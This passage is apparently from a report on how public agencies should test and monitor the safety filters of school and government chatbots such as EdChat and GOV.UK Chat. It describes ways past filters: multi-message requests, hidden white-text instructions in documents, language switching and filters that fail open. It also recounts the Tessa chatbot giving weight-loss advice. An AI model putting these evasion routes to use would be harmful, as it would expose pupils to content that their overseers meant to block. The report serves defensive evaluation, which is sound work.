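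For three of the applications, NIST (2025) gives example scores for rule violations from 0 to 10, where higher is worse:

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 3.00 | 3.87 | 3.42 |
| Television guide | 5.00 | 5.40 | 3.26 |
| Meal planner | 5.33 | 4.24 | 2.50 |

NIST warns against comparing applications, so only differences within a row are meaningful. As expected, red teaming produced worse scores than field use in every row. But the gap was small for the travel planner, and the meal planner scored worst on the fixed prompts. Those prompts included requests for recipes suitable for people with nut allergies and coeliac disease, so they may have tested the meal planner's rules more directly than the red teamers did.

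The scores are rough. NIST lists measuring uncertainty as future work, and in 111 of 741 judgments (15%), annotators couldn't decide whether an application had broken a rule. Still, one comparison supports the concern that ordinary users don't notice when a filter fails. The television guide received a risk score of 0 based on field testers' answers about whether it had revealed spoilers, but annotators gave it 3.26 for violations in field use. Part of the difference may come from permitted information that the guide withheld, which the question about spoilers didn't cover.

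Field testing can also provide evidence that red teaming can't. NIST expects it to show what content people encounter, how often interactions do good or harm, and for whom. A red team can estimate an attacker's chance of success, but an agency needs evidence from real use to know how many attackers to expect.

Multiplying the number of people who attempt misuse by the testers' success rate gives an estimate of how many would succeed. Suppose again that 50 of a school system's 50,000 pupils seriously try to misuse the chatbot. In the invented results, two of the three school leavers got at least one harmful answer within ten hours. At that rate, about 33 of the 50 pupils would succeed if they were equally persistent. Three testers are too few for a reliable estimate, and the plausible range runs from about 5 pupils to all 50. If 20 of 30 testers had succeeded, the range would narrow to between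 24 and 41.

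## Testing the layers together, and again after changes

Red teamers attack a system as a whole. When an attack fails, they may not learn which safeguard stopped it, or whether the others would have stopped it without that one. To find out, an agency has to test the architecture, meaning how the model, the safeguards and the surrounding services work together and what happens when one of them fails. Agencies and suppliers often vouch for their architecture, but they use the word for different things.

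### Secure hosting and strong safeguards

The South Australia Department for Education runs EdChat in a private tenancy, a part of Microsoft's cloud that other customers can't enter. The department says EdChat has better data security than public chatbots and better protection from inappropriate content. It keeps the data in Australia and doesn't send it back to ChatGPT. These measures protect pupils' messages from outsiders but don't affect the chatbot's replies.

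Private hosting and content filtering are separate improvements, since a chatbot could have either without the other, but Microsoft's 2023 article treats them almost as one. It presents the private tenancy as the reason EdChat has built-in safety controls, then moves straight to the content filter.

In *Beyond the hype*, Insight, the company that designed EdChat's interface, describes "fault tolerant" services that log conversations and balance the workload. A fault-tolerant service keeps running when one of its parts fails, which is useful during a lesson. But if the failed part is the filter, it may be safer for the chatbot to stop answering.

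Each meaning needs its own evidence. Security specialists can try to break into the database, and engineers can simulate 5,000 pupils logging in at once. A system could pass both tests without receiving any harmful messages, so neither result supports a claim about the filters.

### When two filters make the same mistake

GOV.UK Chat has one filter that checks questions before the model answers and another that checks the answers. The Government Digital Service also uses a question router, in which a language model classifies each message, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that GOV.UK guidance can answer. The router then selects a type of response from a fixed list, which helps the chatbot avoid harmful and irrelevant requests.

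It is tempting to multiply the miss rates of such layers. If two filters each miss 5% of harmful exchanges and their misses are independent, only 0.25% get past both. If the misses tend to fall on the same exchanges, the share that gets past both is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is each filter's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.3, the result is about 1.7%, nearly seven times as high. Of 10,000 harmful exchanges, about 168 get through instead of 25.

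Two filters can miss the same messages even if they have no technical connection, because some messages are harder to recognise. If 10% of harmful messages use new slang, and each filter misses 41% of those and 1% of the rest, each filter misses 5% overall. Even if the filters err independently within each group, about 1.7% of all harmful messages get past both, and nearly all of these use the slang. Harmful messages from a pupil who always uses the slang will get past both filters about 17% of the time.

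Extra layers also add false alarms, since a harmless exchange has to pass all of them. Two filters that each block 1% of harmless exchanges together block between 1% and 2%.

Software engineers once hoped that programs written by separate people would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, using 27 programs that students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests.

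They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, four programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles themselves. Because computers round numbers, comparing cosines can give the wrong answer in borderline cases.

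How much a second program helped depended heavily on which program it was paired with. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one of the Irvine programs failed every one of them too. Another Irvine program failed about ten times as often overall as that one but shared only 36 of the 323 failures, so it would have been a much better partner. An agency choosing a second filter should likewise check how many of the first filter's misses each candidate catches, because the candidate with the higher overall score may add less protection.

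Supporters of multi-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper limits its conclusion to one application and does not claim that multiple versions are useless. The experiment's short geometry programs also differ a good deal from filters that judge language.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that language models share errors too. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An agency that buys its model from one firm and its filter from another may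 therefore get less variety than it expects.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. If two filters' misses were that closely correlated, 3.9% of harmful exchanges would get past both, and the second filter would add little. These studies tested forecasts and exam questions, not safety decisions, so an agency can't use them to estimate the correlation between its own filters.

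How a system combines its layers also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Layered filters can benefit even when only one of them is right, because a single filter is enough to block an exchange.

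An agency can measure the combined miss rate without estimating a correlation. It generates answers to harmful requests with the input filter switched off, runs each exchange through both filters, and counts the ones that both miss. If each filter misses 50 of 1,000 exchanges, they would both miss two or three if their errors were independent. A count of 17 would show that the filters share a weakness, and staff could read those exchanges to identify it. The Government Digital Service reports testing GOV.UK Chat's components separately and the system as a whole, but its account doesn't include a count of joint misses.

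### Switching layers off and making them fail

Testers can also make a copy of the chatbot, switch off one safeguard at a time, and send the same harmful requests to each version. The table gives invented results for 400 requests:

| Filters running | Harmful answers that reached the user |
|---|---|
| Both | 6 |
| Output filter only | 9 |
| Input filter only | 31 |
| Neither | 120 |

If the output filter failed, the input filter would cut the number of harmful answers reaching users from 120 to 31. A manager looking for savings might still drop the input filter, because removing it adds only three harmful answers while the output filter is working. The last row shows that the model's trained refusals and instructions stop 70% of the requests on their own.

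A filter can also fail by not responding. A system *fails open* if it then carries on without the check, and *fails closed* if it stops. Knight and Leveson describe a fail-closed design used by Swedish State Railways around Gothenburg, where two programs controlled the traffic and the signals turned red if the programs' results differed.

According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, an older version of the documentation for the family of services that EdChat uses, if the filter was down or too slow, the request would "still complete without content filtering". The application received the usual success code, so its developers had to check a separate field for an error message. Microsoft may have changed this since, and a developer can make an application withhold any answer that carries the error. Published accounts of EdChat don't explain what it does when the filter fails.

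An outage in a system that fails open can also disable alerts, because the filter produces no verdict to trigger them. If the filter were unavailable 0.1% of the time, pupils would have unfiltered access for almost nine hours a year. Testers can check whether a system fails open by replacing the filter with a dummy that never replies and seeing whether the user still gets an answer. They should also test the real filter under heavy load, since it is most likely to time out when several schools log in at nine o'clock. If the system fails closed, a class may lose its chatbot mid-lesson, but pupils can use a textbook instead.

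Some requests become harmful only over several messages. A pupil might ask for a story about a girl at school, give the girl a classmate's name, then write "make the next part meaner". The same Microsoft documentation describes checking the latest user message for the four categories of harm, but the pupil's last message contains almost nothing to detect, though the output filter may still catch the reply. Testers should send each harmful request both in a single message and spread over ten, with all the layers running.

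Images, recordings and files need separate tests. Microsoft's *Content filter*, a later version of the documentation, states that the filtering doesn't apply to audio models such as Whisper. It also states that the service can detect instructions hidden in a document only if the application marks which text came from the document. For example, a worksheet from the internet could contain white text on a white background telling the chatbot to insult the reader, and the detector wouldn't look for it without those marks. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) tells developers to manage the risk of functions that a system doesn't need, such as image input in a text-only chatbot. Switching off such a function is usually easier than testing it.

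A change of language can weaken both filters at once. If each misses 40% of harmful exchanges in Vietnamese, at least 16% will get past both, unless one filter is especially good at catching what the other misses.

These results apply only if the live system has the settings the testers used. Microsoft's customers create a filter configuration and assign it to a particular deployment of a model, and they can set different thresholds for questions and answers. Someone might switch a filter to its label-only mode to investigate a fault and forget to switch it back. An audit should compare the live settings with the tested ones, then send a few test messages from an ordinary pupil account to check that the filter blocks them and that the alert reaches the right person.

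### One configuration at a time

Test results apply only to the combination of model, instructions, filters and settings that was tested. The South Australian department may have had good reason to plan different EdChat settings for different groups after the first trial, since a Year 12 history class needs to discuss violence that a Year 7 class doesn't. But the trial used the original settings, so it can't show that the new ones are safe. Four categories of harm, each with three possible thresholds for questions and three for answers, allow 6,561 combinations of settings. The department needs to test only the few it intends to use.

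Since the first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023, the team has rebuilt the software, moved to Anthropic's models, and given the chatbot the ability to ask clarifying questions. The Government Digital Service designed it to accept new models as they become available. A new model may have stronger or weaker trained refusals than the old one, and may write in ways that the output filter handles differently.

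A change that makes the chatbot more pleasant to use can also affect its safeguards. GOV.UK Chat takes an average of 10.7 seconds to answer, and users were more satisfied when the team simulated faster replies. The team is therefore considering *streaming*, which shows the beginning of an answer while the model is still writing the rest. It acknowledges that this would require redesigning some of the safeguards. The output filter now checks complete answers. With streaming, it would have to check fragments, and might detect a problem only after the user had read half the answer. The team could reduce this risk by holding back each paragraph until the filter had checked it, but that would give up some of the speed. Either design would need new tests, because the 508 attacks blocked in the pilots were blocked by a system that checked whole answers.

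The team is also experimenting with agentic AI, which carries out tasks for users as well as answering questions. A filter that checks text for illegal advice won't detect that the chatbot has submitted the wrong form.

### How Tessa changed after its trial

An American chatbot called Tessa shows what can happen when a system changes after researchers have studied it. Researchers designed Tessa to deliver Body Positive, a programme for women aged 18 to 30 at risk of an eating disorder. According to *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, the programme had an introduction and eight conversations, and was designed for a randomised controlled trial. It reduced users' concerns about weight and shape, according to a survey of similar tools in *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents' Body Image and Mental Health*.

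Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) gives the best account of what followed. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the original team, said the version they had studied could give only prewritten responses. In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa for the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), added a feature that could generate new answers. Cass's chief executive said NEDA's contract covered the change, but NEDA's chief executive said nobody had told the organisation and it would not have approved.

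Shortly before the failure became public, NEDA was still telling the news site Motherboard that Tessa was "rule-based", according to an article preserved in the AI Incident Database. Then, in late May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had once had an eating disorder, tried the chatbot. It told her she could lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after she supplied screenshots.

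The studied version had faults too. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* disputes that it was rule-based, because it included a "proprietary AI algorithm". When one user wrote of hating their appearance and having no friends, Tessa encouraged them to keep recognising their great qualities. NEDA had also passed on a complaint in October 2022 about advice to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. Cass attributed that advice to the prewritten script, though Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. The generative feature therefore may not explain every bad answer. But the trial had tested whether a programme of scripted conversations helped people, so its result couldn't show whether answers generated by a different system were sound.

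A small random check of the new version could easily have missed the problem. People exchanged 25,000 messages with Tessa over the holiday weekend at the end of May, and Cass found fault with about 25 of them, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. At that rate of one in 1,000, someone reading 500 random messages would have had about a 61% chance of seeing none that Cass faulted. A tester who knew the subject and asked about losing weight would probably have found the problem within minutes, as Maxwell did.

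Eating-disorder chatbots still rely mostly on scripted answers, which *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* attributes partly to the publicity about Tessa. A school system could use scripts selectively, for example by having its chatbot send a fixed reply approved by counsellors when a pupil mentions self-harm. The wording would stay the same if the model changed, but the department would still have to test whether the system recognises when to send the reply.

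### Deciding when to test again

The British code of practice requires developers and operators to consider the security risks of any new or updated setting, and recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again. Developers should keep a log of changes to instructions and configuration, and help operators evaluate a new model, for example through preview access. Operators should be able to restore an earlier version that worked. The code concerns cyber security, but these rules suit content filters equally well. With such a log and a contract that required notice of changes, NEDA and Cass would have had less room to disagree about what NEDA knew.

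An agency can't repeat every test after every correction to a sentence in the instructions. It can, however, decide beforehand which events require which tests:

| Event | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model | All labelled tests, joint misses, and red teaming |
| New threshold or list of banned words | Misses and false alarms in the affected categories |
| New instructions to the model | Regression set and a short adversarial test |
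| Images, files or voice added | The same harmful requests in each new form |
| Streaming introduced | Output filter, long answers, and filter outages |
| Younger pupils or a new language group admitted | Labelled examples from that group, and alert workload |
| Serious incident or a new bypass method published | The reported case, with many variations |

The agency should write these rules into its contract, along with a notice period. It should also run a fixed regression set every week, because a supplier might change a hosted filter or model without the agency noticing. If the results shift and the agency has logged no changes of its own, it can ask the supplier to explain.

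The need for frequent testing shouldn't delay updates indefinitely, since an update may fix a weakness that attackers already know about. In an emergency, an agency might install the update immediately, run the regression set the same day, and finish the slower tests within two weeks.

### Monitoring after release

Monitoring is the only way to see how pupils use the system after a year of getting used to it. The British code recommends that operators analyse their logs for unexpected behaviour and watch for sudden and gradual changes. For a safety filter, this analysis has to include conversations the filter didn't flag.

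Suppose staff read 300 unflagged conversations each month, chosen at random. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a harmful answer, the staff have about a 26% chance of finding at least one each month. If an update raises the rate to one in 100, the chance rises to 95%. A sample this size can therefore reveal a serious decline fairly quickly, but not a slight one.

If twelve months of samples, or 3,600 conversations, contained no harmful answers, the agency could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 0.08%, provided the system had stayed the same. If the department had changed models in month nine, only the last few samples would be direct evidence about the new system. The agency should therefore record which version produced each conversation. It can also read extra conversations that are long, late at night or in less common languages, as long as it reports them separately from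 the random sample.

Incident reports can reveal failures that the sample is too small to catch, but they can't give a failure rate because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. They are more useful if someone reads them together. Besides the complaint of October 2022, Cass's chief executive described another early in 2023, about an answer from the generative feature that fell outside NEDA's guidelines. He said the company dealt with it right away, but NEDA's chief executive said she did not know which case he meant. A generated answer from a supposedly scripted chatbot should have prompted a review of the whole system months before Maxwell tried it.

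People outside the agency also need somewhere to report a bypass. Maxwell reported the problem on social media as well as to NEDA. The British code requires a clear and accessible policy for disclosing vulnerabilities. For GOV.UK Chat, that could be a form in the app and a promise to reply within a few days. EdChat isn't open to the public, so pupils are the people most likely to discover a bypass, and few will report one if they expect to be punished for finding it. The department could promise not to discipline a pupil who reports a method promptly and hasn't used it to hurt anyone.

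None of this necessarily protects the pupil using the chatbot at that moment. The department doesn't watch EdChat in real time, and an out-of-hours alert may wait until the next school day. An alert triggered at 9pm on a Friday could wait 59 hours, until 8am on Monday, or longer over a holiday weekend. The department could record when each alert was triggered, when someone read it and when someone contacted the pupil, then publish the typical and longest delays so that parents could judge how useful the alerts are at night.

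## How a public agency can judge the evidence as a whole

An education department deciding on a chatbot release may have a year of logs, a labelled test, a red-team report and the supplier's assurances, and these may conflict. Suppose the filters catch 95% of harmful test messages but block 8% of ordinary health questions, and one tester in twelve gets past them within an afternoon. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm the department will accept, and to whom, which more testing can't determine. If the department decides this after seeing the results, it will be tempted to choose a standard the chatbot already meets.

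The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several outside researchers have worked out ways to avoid this. They wrote for companies that build the most advanced models, so an agency that buys a chatbot has to adapt their methods.

### Five steps to a decision

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that the developer first state what the safeguards must achieve, against whom, and under which assumptions. The developer can turn a rule in its usage policy, such as a ban on cyber attacks, into a requirement that the safeguards prevent such attacks. A school rule against bullying might become "the safeguards must stop a fifteen-year-old who spends a weekend trying from getting degrading text about a classmate". Testers can show that a chatbot fails a requirement this specific, which they can't do with a general promise of safety.

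The next step is to list the safeguards. System safeguards, such as filters, limit what people can get from the chatbot once they have access. Access safeguards, such as a school login, limit who can use it. Maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time. Writing the list can reveal a gap before any testing, for example if nobody can name who reads alerts on Saturdays.

The developer then gathers and documents evidence from red teaming, fixed test sets and automated attacks. Next, it plans regular reassessments, since people will find new bypass methods. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so. The institute recommends showing this justification to outsiders who can criticise it, and sees value in publishing it, with redactions if necessary. The full paper, *Principles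 for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template of questions for developers.

The steps are most useful when taken in that order. If the Government Digital Service had announced before its pilots how many successful bypass attempts would delay the release of GOV.UK Chat, readers could have compared the result with that number.

### The argument of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Clymer and colleagues wrote an example for an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Its main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't raise the risk of that harm above a set threshold.

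Three claims support it. The first is that the assistant could raise the risk above T only by helping novices along a particular route to harm. The second is that the risk from that route stays below T while the safeguards are in place and the developer follows its own rules. The third is that the safeguards will stay in place. The researchers break the second claim into parts small enough to check. For example, the test requests must represent what real users would ask, and the testers must be more skilled than the novices.

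To find out whether the risk is below T, the developer has to turn the testers' results, which are measured in hours of effort, into an amount of harm. The formula for annual risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts a year and D is the expected damage from each success. The function f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend on an attempt, and p(t) is their chance of success after spending time t. Safeguards lower p(t) because time spent on evasion is time not spent on the attempt itself. The developer calculates R with the safeguarded assistant and again with no assistant, then subtracts. The result, called the uplift, is the risk that the assistant adds. (The paper's printed formula for the case with no assistant uses the success curve for an unprotected one, which must be a misprint.)

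In an invented example, 40 people attempt a certain crime each year, of whom 30 give up after 4 weeks and 10 after 20 weeks. The safeguards double the time everything takes, so someone who spends 20 weeks gets only as far as they would have in 10 weeks with an unprotected assistant.

| | Chance of success after 4 weeks | Chance of success after 20 weeks | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
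| No assistant | 0% | 2% | 0.2 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 10% | 1.3 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0% | 4% | 0.4 |

The assistant adds 0.2 successes a year with safeguards and 1.1 without them. If the developer had set its threshold at 0.5, it could release the assistant only with safeguards.

Clymer and colleagues add three rules. The developer doesn't release an assistant whose estimated risk is above T. After release, testers keep looking for weaknesses, including on social media and black markets. The developer acts before the estimated risk passes T, by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, by restricting access.

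The example allows one month for such a correction, a period the researchers call arbitrary. They check it by simulating the worst case, in which somebody publishes a method that defeats all the safeguards at once. The risk rises quickly but takes about three months to pass T, so one month is fast enough in that example.

The researchers call this a toy model with very uncertain inputs, though they think it is generally better than no model. Several entries in the list of evidence consist only of "expert assessment". A safety case makes such judgements visible so that critics can challenge each one, but the judgements may still be wrong.

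### What an agency can use

A frontier developer can test its model without safeguards, retrain its filters every day and ban users across its whole service. An education department that buys a chatbot can't do any of this, and it doesn't need a formula for estimating large-scale harm. But it knows its users better than the developer. It can state its requirements, test the finished system, and switch the chatbot off for a year group the same afternoon it finds a problem.

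A school will probably have to act in less than a month, because a pupil needs only a few minutes to get a cruel paragraph and send it round his class. Clymer and colleagues leave harms that happen this quickly as an open question. A school's rule for acting should therefore set a time limit in hours and name a person who can restrict access without calling a meeting.

The risk that a school chatbot adds is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it, when some pupils would have used a public chatbot. This difference is worth estimating even with rough numbers. To rely on the comparison, the department needs to find out how many pupils would really switch from a public chatbot to the school's.

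A department also can't assume that a developer's test results apply to its own chatbot. CDT and Data & Society, two American non-profits, gave two reasons for this in comments on draft US guidance for managing misuse of powerful models. The developer may have measured something that has little to do with the final application, and the organisation that adapts the model may get around the developer's safeguards, deliberately or by accident. The non-profits want developers to explain how uncertain it is that their test results apply to the final application. A department can ask its supplier for that explanation before signing a contract.

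The claim that there is only one route to harm is harder to apply to a school's chatbot. Blocking harmful text does little for a lonely pupil who comes to depend on the chatbot, so the school can't honestly argue that its filters deal with every serious danger. It can make a narrower case about harmful content and treat emotional dependence separately.

### A safety case for a school chatbot

The table sketches such a case for a chatbot used in Years 7 to 12. Its rows are the five claims people make when they call a filter safe. The numbers are illustrative, and a department should publish its own before the tests begin.

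| Claim | Evidence | Threshold | If the chatbot doesn't meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils rarely meet harmful content in ordinary use | Staff read 8,000 random conversations from the pilot | At most 3 seriously harmful answers | No release |
| The safeguards stop curious pupils | 30 recent school leavers each try for 15 minutes | None gets a seriously harmful answer | Years 11 and 12 only |
| The safeguards stop or slow determined pupils | 12 testers, two of them professionals, each try for 10 hours | For at least 10 testers, an adult reads an alert before any harmful answer appears | School hours only, with a teacher present |
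| Legitimate questions get through | 300 ordinary questions each from history, health and civics | At most 9 blocked in any subject | Narrower release that leaves out that subject |
| All this stays true after launch | A regression set before each update, and 300 random conversations a month | No clear rise in misses, and no unexplained serious failure | Return to the earlier version, or suspend the service |

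The first threshold allows three harmful answers in 8,000 conversations so that a system much safer than the target is likely to pass. If the department instead read 3,000 conversations and found no harmful answers, it could be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. But if the true rate were one in 5,000, a fifth of the target, a sample of 3,000 would still contain at least one harmful answer about 45% of the time, and the system would fail. Reading 8,000 conversations and allowing three harmful answers gives about the same assurance, and the same system would pass about 92% of the time. At a minute per conversation, the larger sample takes 133 hours to read instead of 50.

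The department must also decide whether one seriously harmful answer in 1,000 conversations is acceptable. If 50,000 pupils used the chatbot as much as pupils used EdChat in its first full year, they would have about 470,000 conversations a year, and about 470 seriously harmful answers at that rate. If the minister would be unwilling to state that number publicly, the department should choose a stricter threshold and pay for more conversations to be read.

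The test with 30 school leavers gives a less precise estimate. If none of them succeeds, up to about 10% of similar pupils might still succeed within 15 minutes. Restricting the chatbot to Years 11 and 12 is a reasonable response to a failure here because older pupils cope better with a harmful answer. They are also better at getting past filters, so the restriction would be a poor response to a failure in the third row.

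The test in that third row checks people as well as software. The Department for Education's standards for England ask that high-risk alerts reach a school's safeguarding lead "within an agreed timescale", and this test would show whether they do so. A tester who never gets a harmful answer counts as a pass. If nobody reads alerts at night, the chatbot will probably fail at night however good its filter is, and the department can either hire someone or close the service after school. Twelve testers are too few to measure the success rate precisely. If ten of them pass, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 50% to nearly 100%.

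The department needs a separate requirement for messages from pupils in distress, because a random sample of conversations will include too few of them. The department and its counsellors could write 300 test messages disclosing self-harm, and require the system to give an approved reply and send an alert for at least 297. With three failures, the true failure rate could still be about 2.6%.

The claims also depend on each other. If the chatbot blocks too many health questions and the department loosens the filter, it has to repeat the tests with curious and determined pupils. The first row needs conversations from a pilot, but pilot pupils also deserve protection, so the department should finish the tests in the next three rows before inviting them.

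### What official rules require

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House's budget office (OMB), sets detailed rules for US federal agencies. The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights, safety or access to services. Before deploying such a system, agencies must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If they can't see its code, model or data, they must test it another way, such as by sending it queries and observing the answers.

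The memorandum doesn't specifically require adversarial testing, but it lists adversarial evasion as a source of risk, so an agency that tested only ordinary queries would ignore a danger OMB named. The agency may do the testing itself. Someone who wasn't involved in development must review the impact assessment, but that reviewer works for the same agency. Agencies must publish a list of their AI uses and a summary of each exemption they grant themselves, but the memorandum doesn't require them to publish test results.

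Whether these rules would cover a chatbot depends on what it does. National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered the creation of America.gov in September 2026, and that people will be able to use it to ask questions in plain language and, for some services, complete transactions. A chatbot that explains a benefit might fall outside the definition of high-impact AI, but one that handles applications could fall within it, because OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for decisions about applying for critical federal services.

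Agencies have some freedom to read the definition narrowly. OMB's list also includes pre-employment screening, but FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the government's personnel agency has advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact. The argument presumably depends on the words "principal basis", since a person still makes the decision. If many agencies accept this argument, many systems that influence important decisions will not have to meet the testing rules.

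Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are small, short and approved by the agency's chief AI officer, and if people can opt in and out where possible. The agency should still apply the practices where it can. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts about 3,600 federal uses of AI, most of them in pilots or earlier stages. Many of these wouldn't be high-impact anyway, and it makes sense to let an agency experiment before it tests everything. But if an agency uses the exemption to skip tests, it can't later cite the pilot in place of them.

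England's standards for schools are more explicit about attacks but less so about evidence. They call for protection against jailbreaking and for "sufficient" testing, but don't specify how many attacks a product should withstand, who should attempt them, or for how long. Responsibility lies with the supplier, whose claims need "robust and transparent evidence". The standards call for some documents to be published, including a mental health crisis protocol and a plan for monitoring effects on children's development, but not the results of safety tests.

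The Department for Education's *Generative AI product safety expectations*, the predecessor of the standards, had an identically worded jailbreaking clause. A year later, the department was still looking for ways to explain what the standards mean in practice. AIEOU, a University of Oxford group working with the department, invites visual examples in its *Call for Submissions*. These may help a designer, but a common test and a pass mark would be more useful to a school choosing between two products.

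Australia's national framework for schools also expects testing before use, but a department could claim to have done this with a labelled test, a red-team exercise or a trial in which nobody checked for harmful content the filter had missed. The guardrail advice from Singapore's GovTech is more practical because an agency that follows it can measure each filter's errors before connecting it to a model.

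None of these texts gives a school system a ready-made standard for robustness, so a department that meets the rules still has to decide how hard testers should try to get past its chatbot's safety filters.

### Who does the testing

A vendor's case study is useful for facts the vendor has no reason to distort. Microsoft's account of EdChat can show which schools took part and how the developers connected the system. It is also fairly credible where it reports a weakness, such as the inaccurate answers pupils found. Because Microsoft sells the filters, its judgement that they worked deserves much less weight without figures.

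Suppliers of school products have similar incentives. Teachmate (2026), a British company whose tools more than 380,000 educators use, published a table setting out how it meets each of England's new standards. Its chief executive and chief technology officer had worked with the Department for Education to develop those standards. Their experience probably made the standards more practical, and the table gives a buyer something to check. But Teachmate is assessing its own product against rules it helped to write, so a buyer should ask for the tests that support each entry.

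A careful commissioned review can still fail to answer a buyer's question, because the client chooses what to study. For EdChat, the department asked the outside analysts to study usage, so even complete independence would not have led them to report on filter failures.

Outside testers can show that a system breaks, and a failed attack by a skilled team is much stronger evidence of safety than a failed attack by a curious user. But readers often learn about this testing only from the organisation that was tested. Oak National Academy is the public body behind Aila, a lesson-planning assistant for England's teachers. Its page *AI in education* describes "sustained 'jailbreaking' testing by leading experts" before launch. The Government Digital Service gives more detail in its official record for GOV.UK Chat. It lists two jailbreaking assessments, one involving AISI and the other part of an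 IT health check completed in September 2025. It reports that both highlighted the chatbot's overall resilience but warned that nobody could guarantee every attempt would fail.

This is good news for GOV.UK Chat, and the warning makes the summary more believable. But the agency describes "overall resilience" without giving the number of attempts or successes. Both assessments also came before the October 2025 pilot, so they can't show how later versions perform.

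Working for a different company from the supplier does not by itself make a tester independent. If the supplier chooses the tester, limits the testing time and decides whether anyone sees the report, the tester has little power to report bad results. The agency should choose and pay the tester itself, agree the plan before testing, and let the tester publish a summary whatever the result. It should not make follow-up work depend on a favourable report.

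Red teams need more than technical skill. CDT and Data & Society recommend including subject experts, teaching the teams common ways around safeguards, and letting them test systems in realistic conditions. A school's team might pair a professional security tester with a counsellor who knows which answers would hurt a pupil with an eating disorder.

Making every test fully independent may be too expensive. The AISI principles describe a cheaper option, in which the developer gathers the evidence and a third party assesses it. An agency could run its own labelled tests each month, have an outside expert recheck a random sample of the labels once a year, and use outside attackers only for the first release and major changes.

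### What to put in the contract

Much of this testing requires the supplier's cooperation. A supplier may suspend accounts that send harmful messages, keep its filter's scores secret or change the model without telling anyone. The department has the most power to prevent this before it signs the contract.

The contract should give the department and its chosen testers a copy of the chatbot with the same model, filters and settings as the live service, and permission to attack it. It should also let them see the filter's scores and test what happens when the filter fails. The supplier should promise not to train its filters on the department's private test messages. OMB similarly encourages federal agencies to make sure vendors don't train their systems on known test data.

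The department also needs complete logs that record the time, the version, each filter's result and the messages that no filter stopped. It should control who can read them, since they contain children's messages. It could require 30 days' notice of changes, a preview of the new version and the right to keep the old one until tests are finished, with an exception for urgent repairs.

The US government already asks for details of filters that suppliers may say are trade secrets, though it does so for a different purpose. A White House memorandum from December 2025 is meant to keep language models politically neutral. It may require vendors that didn't develop the model to reveal the controls they add, including "classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning, content moderation and filters", according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). Agencies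 should make the requirements a condition of payment and be able to end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The Pentagon has since written standard contract language for its buyers.

Those terms don't cover protecting children, but they show that a large customer can demand information about filters and attach a penalty to refusal. A single school can't do that, so state departments or groups of schools should negotiate together. A department might withhold part of the fee until the chatbot passes its tests, which would give the supplier a reason to help the testers.

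### What to publish

Agencies sometimes withhold test results for fear of helping attackers. Some details would help them, including the exact wording of a successful attack, the chatbot's private instructions, lists of blocked terms, and unfixed weaknesses. An agency should share these details only with the people who need them.

Most of what a parent needs is much less sensitive. The department can publish the requirements and thresholds, the version and date, who tested the chatbot, and who paid for the testing. It can also report how many testers there were, how many hours they worked, what kinds of request they tried, how many times they succeeded, and how long the first success took. It can add the miss and false alarm rates for each category and language, and say which thresholds the chatbot failed and what the department did about it.

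GOV.UK Chat's record already gives the exact identifier of the model it used in October 2025. This is probably more useful to an attacker, who could practise on the same model elsewhere, than knowing that testers worked for 120 hours. The record does not disclose the team's evaluation questions, which is sensible if the team wants to reuse them.

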